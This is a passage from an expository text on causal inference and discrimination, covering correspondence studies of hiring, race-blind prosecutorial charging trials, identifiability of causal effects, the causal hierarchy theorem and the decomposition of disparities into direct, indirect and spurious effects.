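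Leavitt points out that researchers use "confounding" to mean either that race is correlated with other features of the file, such as the address, or that the kind of file a prosecutor receives is related to how that prosecutor tends to decide. Only the second biases the estimate of an effect one has already chosen. In one of his examples, the probability that a file is marked Black is one quarter for arrestees from better-off neighborhoods with no record and three quarters for those from poor neighborhoods with a long record. If every prosecutor faces the same probabilities, one can average the decisions for each kind of file and weight the averages to estimate either effect without bias. But if prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs receive more Black arrestees' files and also charge more readily, those averages mix the effect of the file with differences among the prosecutors.

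The data must include every kind of file that has weight in the chosen effect. If almost no white people are arrested in Brownsville, the data provide little evidence about how prosecutors would treat a white arrestee from there. An all-else-equal comparison there depends heavily on those few cases, whereas a within-race comparison gives them little weight. An experimenter can create the missing files and assign them to prosecutors at random, but a researcher using court records has only the files that reached each prosecutor and must rely on assumptions about how they got there.

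## Why the experiment is seldom possible and what substitute experiments measure

Random assignment would make most of those assumptions unnecessary. If a coin toss gives each person a value of S, no common cause can link S to the decision, so the frequency P(y | s) among the people who received s estimates P(y | do(s)). To measure the total effect of sex on admission to a college, a researcher would have to:

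1. assign a sex at random to each member of a large population at conception;
2. let them all grow up under society's existing norms without intervening again;
3. record about twenty years later whether the college admits each of them, counting those who never apply as not admitted;
4. compare the two groups' admission rates, assuming that nobody's result depends on the sex anyone else received.

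### Where the experiment breaks down

Nobody can carry out the first step. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2022), in *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*, use changing a job applicant's gender as their example of a physically impossible experiment, and Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, write the same of race. (Whether the change is even conceivable is the philosophical dispute of the previous section.)

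An experiment that starts later in life, such as at a job application, takes nearly everything in the applicant's file as given, including schooling, health, address and work history. It therefore misses any effects that race and sex have already had on them. This obstacle is one of principle, because no budget or legal permission would let researchers undo those effects.

Other obstacles are practical. Asking randomly chosen schools and employers to treat people worse because of their race, and then following the results for decades, would be expensive, unethical and usually illegal. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race or sex. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, note that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race has nominally violated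 the act, whatever the motive.

The effects of discrimination build up over decades as people move from one institution to the next. Suppose a first employer hires 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of equally qualified Black applicants. All of them later apply to a second employer, which hires 50 percent of white applicants with experience and 20 percent of those without. For Black applicants, both rates are 10 points lower. The second employer therefore hires 38 percent of the white applicants and 22 percent of the Black applicants. An experiment at the second employer would find an effect of 10 points, but the other 6 points of the 16-point gap come from the first employer's decisions. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bohren and colleagues that found this pattern. Inexperienced Black applicants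 received fewer callbacks, so they gained less experience and did worse later. *Contagious Discrimination* (Lu and Mungan, 2026) argues that biased policing, charging and sentencing can also interact, even if courtrooms follow race-blind rules.

The fourth step fails when people compete. Suppose 50 men and 50 women, all equally qualified, apply for 10 places at a college that prefers men. Men get all 10 places, so their admission rate is 20 percent and the women's is zero. If all 100 applicants were men, or all were women, 10 percent would get in. So P(y | do(s)) is the same for both sexes, although a randomized experiment with half the applicants in each group would find a gap of 20 points. That gap is roughly how much one applicant's chance of admission would change if only that applicant's sex changed. The structural causal models of the first section exclude this problem because they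 assume that each person's record depends only on that person's own variables.

### Sending employers matched applications

Substitute experiments change what a decision-maker sees instead of changing the person. In early versions, researchers sent pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) lists the weaknesses of this design: no two actors differ only in race, the actors know the purpose of the study, and hiring them is expensive.

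A correspondence study replaces the actors with fictitious applications and gives them names at random. The intervention is on the name, the unit is an employer reading one application, and the decision is whether to contact the applicant. Three large US studies used this design:

| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Braun and colleagues | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of the experiment | 2001–2002 | 2016–2017 | 2019–2021 |
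| Jobs | Sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago | Jobs for new college graduates across the country | Entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest companies |
| Applications | 4,870 | 36,880 | 83,643 |
| Groups compared | Black and white names | Everyone else and white men | Black and white names |
| Extra applications the first group needs for as many callbacks | 50% | 15% | 9% |

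Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and gave one of each kind a distinctively Black name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. The 3.2-point gap was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names.

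In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, companies contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names within 30 days. The fall from 50 percent to 9 percent in the table is poor evidence that discrimination declined over those two decades. The gap in percentage points shrank much less, from 3.2 to 2.1, and the contact rate was nearly three times as high in the later experiment, so the same gap would be a smaller proportion of it. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large firms may discriminate less than others.

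Discrimination varied widely across companies. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method expected to be wrong about at most about one of them. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, because some favored men and others favored women. These opposite biases cancel in the average, as they did in the two hypothetical departments of Bickel and colleagues.

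Braun and colleagues also assigned credentials at random. In jobs where employers can screen mostly by verifiable criteria, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. Neither credential narrowed the gap in jobs that require more subjective judgment. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 points below white men's in management and 1.7 points below in office support. Because the experiment did not randomly assign employers to types of work, it shows where the gap is larger but cannot establish that the type of work causes the difference.

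Competition between the fictitious applicants could also affect these studies, because an employer who calls one may have less reason to call the next. Braun and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it.

### What a name conveys

Employers may overlook a name or not associate it with a race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common among one race in Massachusetts birth records, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each. They discarded names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are far more common among Black people but that many people do not perceive as Black. If some employers fail to notice the remaining names, the callback gap understates the effect of perceived race. The study also tested only distinctive names, which many African Americans do not have.

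A name may also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between the callback rate for a name and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. They also assigned addresses at random, and a better neighborhood helped applicants with Black names no more than it helped those with white names. If employers had been inferring poverty from the Black names, a good address should have helped those applicants more. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each race and sex and could not reject the hypothesis that names in the same group had the same contact rate (p = 0.24).

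However, comparing names within one race cannot settle whether employers are responding to race or class. If employers associate all distinctively Black names with a lower class to the same degree, contact rates fall equally for all of those names, and the comparison does not reveal the effect of class. Leavitt notes that, on the constructivist view of race, it is not a flaw for a name to change impressions of both race and class, because the experiment then measures the effect of interest.

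Names can also signal age, since they go in and out of fashion. Bertrand and Mullainathan used names from births between 1974 and 1979, which suited applicants in their twenties in 2001. Kline and colleagues chose names common among people born in those same years, but their applicants were between 22 and 58, so some of the youngest had names typical of people in their forties. They conveyed age separately through dates of birth and graduation, and found that companies contacted applicants over 40 less often, by 0.6 points. The age signal probably doesn't bias the racial comparison, because the Black and white names came from the same birth years, but it would if one set of names sounded a generation older than the other.

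### An effect at one decision

Random assignment of names gives both groups the same qualifications on average. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes any effect that race or sex had on the qualifications of real applicants.

Suppose researchers in the small Berkeley model had sent each department identical files under men's and women's names. They would have found a gap of 14 points in the version where the committees favor men, and no gap in the version where the committees ignore sex but fewer women choose science. They could therefore have told the two versions apart, even though the overall admission rates are identical. But they could not have learned why fewer women chose science, or whether sex affected that choice, because they would have chosen the department for every file themselves.

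Experiments with fictitious applications also measure only callbacks, not later decisions such as job offers, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could not convert their results into gaps in hiring or pay. Kline and colleagues warn that a company may treat applicants equally at first contact and discriminate at the interview. These experiments also do not cover jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

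### Removing race from prosecutors' files

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, describe an experiment that would do without names. Take the police report on an arrested person, describe that person at random as Black or white, and see whether the prosecutor files charges. Writing Y(b) and Y(w) for the two possible decisions, the experiment would estimate the average of Y(b) − Y(w) among people whom the police have already arrested. (How race affects who gets arrested is a separate problem.)

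Experiments with prosecutors have come close to this experiment. Robertson and colleagues (2019) varied the stated race of suspects in invented cases and asked prosecutors whether they would file charges. They found no evidence of racial bias, but the answers had no consequences for anyone. To do the same with real cases, someone would have to put false information in the files prosecutors use to decide whether to charge people.

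In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) used real felony cases but only removed information. Their software masked explicit mentions of race, hair and eye color, places, and names, including those of police officers, in reports at the district attorney's office of a large US county. A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, made the final decision and had to explain any change. So the prosecutor knew the suspect's race when deciding whether to file charges, and the intervention only delayed that knowledge.

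The researchers selected up to 20 cases a day at random, but a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review. Prosecutors completed the review in just over 400 cases.

| Share of cases charged | With masked review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Black suspects | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic suspects | 68% | 51% |
| White suspects | 55% | 49% |
| All cases | 57% | 52% |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the differences generally small, but the difference for Hispanic suspects, whom they identified only by surname, is 17 points. That difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between the cases. After adjustment, the odds of a charge with masked review were 0.9 times the odds without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4, which allows for a sizable effect in either direction. The researchers had also found little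 sign of unequal treatment in the office's earlier records, so there may have been little bias for masking to remove. And since a few prosecutors handled both masked and unmasked cases, reading masked reports may have changed how they read the unmasked ones.

### Why masking differs from switching

Switching the stated race compares Y(b) with Y(w). Masking introduces a third possible decision, Y(n), the one a prosecutor makes when the file shows no race. If masking assigned at random reduces the racial gap in charging, the reduction is

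E[Y(b) − Y(n) | Black] + E[Y(n) − Y(w) | white],

where the first average is over Black arrestees' files and the second over white arrestees' files. Whether this sum equals the effect of switching depends on what prosecutors do when they don't see race. In the following invented example, Black and white arrestees have files that are alike in everything relevant to the charge, and switching the stated race on an unmasked file changes the charging rate by 10 points.

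| | Black arrestees charged | White arrestees charged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race shown | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Masked; prosecutors treat race as unknown | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Masked; prosecutors assume everyone is Black | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Masked; prosecutors infer race from other cues | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

In the last row, race has an effect but masking it does not, so a masking trial that shows no effect cannot rule out bias. In the third row, masking closes the gap only because prosecutors charge more white arrestees. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) suggests this could happen where most arrestees belong to one disadvantaged group.

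Masking can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to bias. After reading only the masked felony reports, prosecutors favored charges in 68 percent of cases but filed charges in only 57 percent of the same cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that reports without names may make people seem less human, or that prosecutors expected the full file to contain stronger evidence. They also cite the concern that anonymous hiring can harm minority applicants if employers would otherwise have made allowances for weak points in their résumés.

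Since January 1, 2025, every prosecutor's office in California has had to begin with a review of a redacted file, which raises the question of how well prosecutors can still infer race. Walia and colleagues, who developed redaction software that California offices used in at least 119,030 cases in 2025, studied this in *Justice without Sight?* They had a language model rate the racial cues in 1,445 police reports from 36 states, and used the ratings to predict which arrestees were not white. Given one white and one non-white arrestee from the same county, predictions from the full reports ranked the pair correctly 82 percent of the time. This fell to 70 percent without the information that California requires offices to remove, and to 63 percent without the addresses, neighborhoods, hairstyles and eye color that the software also removes. Predictions from basic facts such as the alleged offense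 were correct 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Prosecutors may do better than these predictions because they know their own counties, or worse because they have not read as much text as a language model.

A law that requires masking in every case also makes the effect of masking harder to measure, because an office that complies has no unmasked cases for comparison. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2024), a registered plan for a larger trial, proposed to randomize about 49,000 cases at five sites, with 34,380 receiving masked review. The planned main outcome was the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. If the gap was 2.75 percentage points and masking removed 90 percent of it, the trial would have about an 81 percent chance of detecting the change. In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that they had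 recently concluded a randomized trial of race-blind charging, but they did not report its results.

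## Why observed data alone do not determine the effect

Substitute experiments measure an effect at one decision. Anyone who wants the total effect of S has to work from records of what happened, which provide only the observational distribution. Without added assumptions, that distribution does not determine P(y | do(s)), however many people the records cover.

### Identifiability

A causal quantity is identifiable if the observational distribution and the stated assumptions together leave it only one possible value. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines this by comparing models. Write Q(M) for the quantity in a structural causal model M, and P(M) for the observational distribution that M produces. Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy them,

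P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

The observed gap between groups, P(y | s) − P(y | s′), is always identifiable because it is calculated from the observational distribution. Makhlouf and colleagues stress that the total effect may not be identifiable. To prove that it is not, it is enough to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observational distribution but have different total effects.

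### Two models of one dataset

Suppose a lender's records contain only S, which is 1 for members of a minority, and Y, which is 1 if the lender approved the loan. Half of the applicants have S = 1. The lender approved 30 percent of them and 50 percent of the others. In both models below, U_S and U_Y are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

In model 1, chance assigns S, and S affects the decision:

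- S = 1 if U_S < 0.5
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.5 − 0.2S

In model 2, a hidden fair coin U, equal to 0 or 1, determines S and also affects the decision, while S affects nothing:

- S = U
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.5 − 0.2U

In model 1, setting S changes the approval rate from 0.5 to 0.3, an effect of −0.2. In model 2, setting S does not affect the coin, so half of the population still has each value of U. The approval rate is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4 whichever value S is set to, and the effect is zero.

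| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with S = 1, approved | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share with S = 1, rejected | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Share with S = 0, approved | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share with S = 0, rejected | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Approval rate if everyone had S = 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Approval rate if everyone had S = 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total effect | −0.2 | 0 |

The four shares are the whole observational distribution, and they are identical. The total effect is therefore not identifiable without further assumptions.

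The trouble comes from people who never appear in the records. If S always equals U, there is nobody with S = 1 and U = 0 until an intervention creates such a person, so the data contain no evidence about how the lender would treat one. Whoever writes the model can choose that approval rate freely. Suppose it is 80 percent, and the rate for people with S = 0 and U = 1 is 40 percent. The records stay the same, but the approval rate would be 0.55 if everyone had S = 1 and 0.45 if everyone had S = 0. The effect is now +0.1, in favor of the group with the lower observed rate. (How far the effect can range is a question of bounds, which a later section calculates.)

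Equal approval rates would not show that S has no effect on a lender's decisions either. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) construct an analogous model in which treatment and recovery are independent in the data, although treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. All the patients who would benefit are among those who never receive the treatment without intervention.

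### Small samples and measurement error

Collecting more data fixes the imprecision of a small sample, but it does not fix this problem. With 100 people in each of the lender's two groups, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap extends about 13 percentage points either side of the estimate. With a million in each group, it extends about 0.1 percentage points. The interval narrows around −0.2 under both models, even though −0.2 is not the effect under model 2.

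No statistical test can distinguish the two models, because they assign the same probability to every possible set of records. Someone who initially thinks the models are equally likely should still think so after seeing ten million records. More generally, Pearl says that prior causal assumptions continue to matter however large the sample is, while prior beliefs about statistical parameters tend to matter less as it grows.

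An example from Makhlouf and colleagues, in which a system decides which teachers to fire, shows the difference. The school's neighborhood, which is missing from the data, affects both the decision and the initial level of a teacher's students. If all teachers started with weak students, 13.5 percent would be fired in one model of this system and 12.5 percent in another. The two models are supposed to produce the same data, but they do so only after rounding, because the overall share of teachers fired is 15.8 percent in one and 15.95 percent in the other. About half a million records would usually be enough to tell these models apart, whereas no number of records could distinguish the two models of the lender.

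Measurement error means that the recorded values are wrong. Suppose the lender's files give the wrong S for a random 10 percent of each group. The approval rates then appear to be 32 and 48 percent, a gap of −0.16. An analyst could estimate the error rate by checking a sample of files against a better source, then divide −0.16 by 0.8 to recover the true gap of −0.2. But this correction yields only the gap, which is the same in both models, and both already assume perfect records.

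If nobody knows the error rate, even the true gap may not be identifiable. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves a result of this kind for electronic health records, which reflect both patients' physiology and how hospitals deliver care. The records do not determine how patients' true physiological state relates to their outcomes. Under the paper's causal graph, this relationship equals the effect of that state on outcomes, so the records do not determine the effect either.

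### The causal hierarchy theorem

The lender's records are not a special case. Causal questions fall into three levels, which Pearl called the ladder of causation:

- observational: how often does the lender approve people with S = 1?
- interventional: how often would it approve people if everyone had S = 1?
- counterfactual: would this rejected applicant have been approved if her S had been different?

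A complete structural causal model answers questions at all three levels. In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next. When they do, the higher level "collapses" to the lower one, which means that every model that agrees with the true model on all the lower-level answers also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones.

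"Almost never" here means that the models in which a collapse occurs have measure zero. Such models exist, but the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution over models is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half.

The step from observation to intervention, however, has no exceptions. For any model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another with the same observational distribution but a different answer to at least one question about interventions. If the variables depend on one another, a single hidden variable produces all the associations in the new model, as in model 2. If the variables are all independent, the new model includes an effect that is hidden in the data, as in the treatment example.

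The word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals, where an exception would be a lender that approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. An experiment would find approval rates of 100 percent and zero, so every rejected applicant would certainly have been approved with the other value of S. Less extreme rates do not determine what would have happened to a rejected applicant. For example, no experiment can distinguish the earlier rule that admits only men on heads and only women on tails from one that ignores sex and admits everyone on heads. For a woman who was rejected, the probability that she would have been admitted as a man is one under the first rule and zero under the second.

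"Measure zero" may mean little for human institutions, which are not random draws from a smooth distribution. Colleges and employers have often excluded whole groups by explicit rule. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of the theorem that does not depend on a probability distribution over models. In this version, the exceptional cases form a "meager" set, a topological notion of smallness, so no amount of experimental data could verify that a case is exceptional. For instance, a lender that has approved everyone in one group so far may have a true approval rate of 99.999 percent. The doubt about measure zero does not apply to the step from observation to intervention, which has no exceptions.

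The amount of missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a fixed-length description can be enough to answer every observational question, but the length of the description needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables.

### What assumptions add

The theorem compares the true model with every other model of the same variables. An assumption rules some of these out. If S and Y have no hidden common cause and Y does not affect S, model 2 is ruled out and the effect equals the gap of −0.2. Knowing that S comes before Y isn't enough to rule out model 2, because that is true in both models.

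Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. What one can identify depends on how much one is willing to assume:

| What the analyst knows besides the data | Can the data determine the effect? |
|---|---|
| Only which variables are conditionally independent | Never in general |
| A causal graph with some hidden common causes | Sometimes |
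| A causal graph with no hidden common causes | Always |

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out." Pearl adds that observational data cannot test a causal assumption in isolation, although they can contradict several assumptions taken together. For example, if a graph has the arrows Z → X → Y and no hidden common causes, then Z and Y should be independent among people with the same X. If they are associated, something in the graph is wrong. But the lender's records contain only S and Y, and any joint distribution of two variables is compatible with their having no hidden common cause, so that assumption has to be defended with outside knowledge.

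### Where confounding of S could come from

The assumption that S and Y share no causes looks easy to defend if S is fixed at birth. Later events cannot change a person's ancestry, for example, so it may seem that S has no causes at all. This argument is fairly good for sex. Chance largely decides whether a child is a boy or a girl, so on average sons and daughters are born into similar families, except where parents choose the sex of their child.

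Race does not work like that. Children inherit their ancestry from the same parents who pass on wealth, a home and a place in society. Model 2 looks artificial because its hidden coin matches S perfectly, but a more realistic model can produce the same records. Suppose three quarters of the minority applicants come from poor families, compared with one quarter of the others. The lender ignores race and approves 20 percent of applicants from poor families and 60 percent of the rest. Then

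- P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3
- P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5

The graph contains the path S ← parents' ancestry → parents' wealth → Y. Changing an applicant's race (S) at birth without changing the parents would not affect the decision (Y).

This answer depends on when the imagined change happens. If all of the difference in wealth is due to discrimination against earlier generations, changing the race of the whole family line would change the parents' wealth too, and the effect would be −0.2. Family wealth is a confounder for the change at birth and a mediator for the change to the family line. An analyst who treats it as a confounder therefore chooses not to count past discrimination as part of the effect of race.

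Observed data alone cannot determine whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. A common rule of thumb defines a confounder as any variable associated with both the presumed cause and the outcome, but Pearl points out that mediators also fit this description. For example, parents' wealth and an applicant's own education may both be correlated with race and with loan approval, but only the applicant's education can result from how others treated the applicant.

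Birthplace raises similar difficulties. Because of where earlier generations settled, groups often live in different regions, and regions differ in their schools and jobs. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, meaning a variable that S does not affect. That is reasonable for a person's address at birth, but an adult's address may result from housing discrimination. A confounder is also not necessarily a fair basis for a decision. Loftus and colleagues mention birthplace and perceived race as things outside people's control that decisions should depend on as little as possible. So one might have to adjust for birthplace to isolate the effect of race, and still object to a lender that considers birthplace.

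Migration can correlate ethnic origin with almost any trait that influences who moves. If a country gives visas mainly to graduates, its immigrants will be unusually well educated, and their children may benefit. A lender could then approve an immigrant group more often than other applicants while treating its members worse than equally educated natives. Recent arrivals also tend to be young, so migration could produce a correlation between race and age, like the one suspected in the COMPAS data, without either affecting the other.

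The COMPAS graph of Plečko and Bareinboim also allows for a hidden common cause of race and sex. Race and sex are nearly unrelated at birth, so if they are correlated among defendants, the most likely explanation is that the courts' records cover only people who were arrested. In an example from Loftus and colleagues, police who search people on the street for drugs single out one race. Their records cover only the people they stopped, and they may then cite those records to justify stopping more people of that race. This is selection bias rather than confounding, because being stopped is a collider, meaning that it depends on both race and other factors, such as behavior, that may be related to carrying drugs. Looking only at people who were stopped can therefore create an association between race and carrying drugs, even if race has no causes.

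## Computing the effect from observed data when the causal graph is known

An analyst who commits to a causal graph can often compute P(y | do(s)) from records alone. The easiest case is a graph in which S has no causes, recorded or hidden. Write the outcome as Y = f(S, U), where U stands for everything else that affects Y, including the background variables behind any mediators. Since nothing links S to U, the people with S = s have the same distribution of U as the whole population, so

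P(y | s) = P(f(s, U) = y | S = s) = P(f(s, U) = y) = P(y | do(s)).

The observed gap between the groups then equals the total effect, without adjustment. The middle step also requires that selection into the records does not depend on both S and U. As the previous section explained, the assumption that S has no causes is safer for sex than for race.

### Adjusting for confounders

If S does have causes, the analyst needs a set Z of recorded variables that satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion:

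- S affects none of the variables in Z;
- Z blocks every path between S and Y that begins with an arrow into S.

The weighted sum from the earlier small confounding example then gives the effect. The derivation uses Y_s for the outcome a person would have if S were set to s.

1. Dividing the population by Z gives P(y | do(s)) = Σ_z P(Y_s = y | z) P(z).
2. Suppose that, among people with the same Z, those who have S = s would respond to s just as the others would. Then the sum equals Σ_z P(Y_s = y | s, z) P(z). This assumption is called no unmeasured confounding.
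3. Suppose that people who already have S = s show the outcome they would have if S were set to s. Then the sum equals Σ_z P(y | s, z) P(z), which contains only observed frequencies. This assumption is called consistency.

The last sum also requires every value of S to occur at every value of Z (overlap), because otherwise some of the frequencies are undefined.

Each assumption can fail in a study of fairness. Consistency fails when one recorded category covers applicants whom the decision-maker treats differently. Suppose a lender's form has a single box for "Hispanic", and loan officers approve 40 percent of the Hispanic applicants who speak with a foreign accent and 60 percent of the others. The approval rate in the records is an average of the two. A white applicant's chance of approval if he were Hispanic would depend on whether he had a foreign accent, so it is undefined until someone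 specifies that. Consistency also fails when applicants compete for a fixed number of places, as in the earlier example of a college with 10 places.

Overlap fails if, say, no minority applicant came from a particular rich suburb. Any estimate of how the lender would treat a minority applicant from there then comes from a statistical model that extrapolates from other places. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails if parents' wealth is correlated with race and helps applicants get loans, but the lender records only the applicant's district. Minority and other applicants from the same district may still have parents of unequal wealth.

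### One table with two possible effects

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. S is 1 for minority applicants, and Z is 1 for an address in a low-income district. The lender approves:

| | Low-income district (Z = 1) | Other districts (Z = 0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants (S = 1) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Other applicants (S = 0) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |

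The raw gap is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. How this gap relates to the effect of S depends on how people came to have these addresses.

Suppose Z is the district where the applicant was born, and the groups differ in it only because of where earlier generations settled. Then Z is a confounder for a change of race at birth. Half of all applicants have each value of Z, so

- P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45
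- P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55

and the total effect is −0.10.

Now suppose that Z is the applicant's current address, that S has no causes, and that landlords have steered minority tenants into low-income districts. Then Z is a mediator, and the total effect is the whole gap of −0.28, which can be split into a direct and an indirect effect. If the lender treated the S = 0 applicants as minority applicants but their addresses stayed the same, their approval rate would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54. This is 0.10 below their actual rate, so the direct effect is −0.10. If they also had the addresses of minority applicants, the rate would fall from 0.54 to 0.36, so the indirect effect is −0.18.

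An analyst who controls for address gets −0.10 in both cases. This is the total effect if address is a confounder, but if address is a mediator, it leaves out the −0.18 that housing discrimination causes. More data of the same kind would not show which graph is correct. Every pair of variables is directly connected in both graphs, so neither graph implies an independence that a test could reject. To choose between them, the analyst has to find out when the address was recorded and how people came to live there.

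Weighting people is another way to compute the adjusted rates, and it shows why weak overlap is a problem. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an estimator that divides each person's outcome by the probability of that person's S given Z. In the table, applicants from other districts have a 0.2 probability of being in the minority group, so each minority applicant from those districts counts five times, while each one from a low-income district counts 1.25 times. The result is (60 × 5 + 120 × 1.25)/1,000 = 0.45, as before. If the probability were 0.01, each person would count a hundred times, and the result could depend on a few unusual cases. A "doubly robust" estimator combines these weights with a model of the outcome. In large samples, it approaches the right answer if either the weights or the outcome model is correct, but it can still be wrong if the graph is wrong.

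### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among dozens of variables is difficult, and for many purposes it is also unnecessary. The standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim asks the analyst only to sort the variables into four groups:

- the sensitive attribute S;
- confounders Z, which S does not affect but which may be correlated with it;
- mediators W, which S may affect;
- the outcome Y.

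Z may affect W and Y, and W may affect Y. No hidden cause connects different groups of variables, apart from whatever makes S and Z correlated. For COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, age and sex go into Z, and juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge go into W. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows within Z and within W do not change the effects below, so people who disagree about whether juvenile offenses affect later charges can still agree on the calculation.

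The model allows the analyst to split an observed disparity into three parts, as Zhang and Bareinboim proposed in 2018. The formula is easiest to read in the form that Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, uses, which lets S take a different value in each of three places. Define

q(i, j, k) = Σ_{z,w} P(y | S = i, z, w) P(w | S = j, z) P(z | S = k).

Here i is the value of S to which the decision responds, j is the value to which the mediators respond, and k is the group whose confounders people have. The observed rates are q(1, 1, 1) and q(0, 0, 0). Changing one place at a time gives

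- direct effect = q(1, 0, 0) − q(0, 0, 0)
- indirect effect = q(1, 1, 0) − q(1, 0, 0)
- spurious effect = q(1, 1, 1) − q(1, 1, 0)

and the three add up to the observed gap. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the last two in the opposite direction and subtract them.) In the loan table, the direct effect is −0.10 whichever group address belongs to. The remaining −0.18 is spurious if address is a confounder and indirect if it is a mediator.

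Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using the attribute in the decision. They connect the indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact, under which an employer may defend a neutral practice as a business necessity. A spurious effect may therefore still be discriminatory, even though changing S would not remove it.

The direct effect here is an average over people with S = 0 rather than over everyone. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than an equally qualified young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an equally qualified older woman. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect averaged over the whole population is zero. But the women who apply are younger on average than the men, so the direct effect averaged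 over women is between 3 and 4 points in favor of men. Averaging over women therefore makes it possible to detect discrimination that cancels out in the overall average, although the result still understates the 20-point gap at each age.

The split can also depend on the order of the changes. Suppose that science departments in the Berkeley model favor men, so that the chance of admission is 0.8 for men in science and 0.1 for everyone else. Half of the women and 70 percent of the men choose science, so 59 percent of men and 10 percent of women are admitted. If the committees' treatment changes first, the direct effect is 35 points and the indirect effect is 14. If the choice of department changes first, the indirect effect is zero, because choosing science does not raise women's chance of admission, and the direct effect is 49. Neither order is more correct. Plečko and Bareinboim propose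 averaging the two, which here gives a direct effect of 42 and an indirect effect of 7, but this is only a convention for dividing 14 points that arise from both changes together.

Hidden common causes damage the calculation to different degrees:

| Hidden common cause of | Total effect | Direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| S and Y | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |
| W and Y | Identifiable by the same formula | Not identifiable without more detail about W |
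| Z and Y | Not identifiable without more detail about Z | Same |
| S and W | Not identifiable without more detail about W | Same |
| Z and W | Not identifiable without more detail about Z and W | Same |

Adding detail to the graph means drawing the individual variables instead of treating them as a group. The hidden cause may affect only some of them, and the others may then be enough to identify the effect, sometimes with a different formula.

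The college where both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants illustrates the second row. Qualification, which the records omit, affects both the choice of department and admission. Half of the women and half of the men get in, so the formula correctly gives a total effect of zero. But with women's choice of departments and men's admission rates, it gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.72, and so a direct effect of 22 points in favor of men and an indirect effect of 22 points against them, when both are zero.

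### Deaths in intensive care

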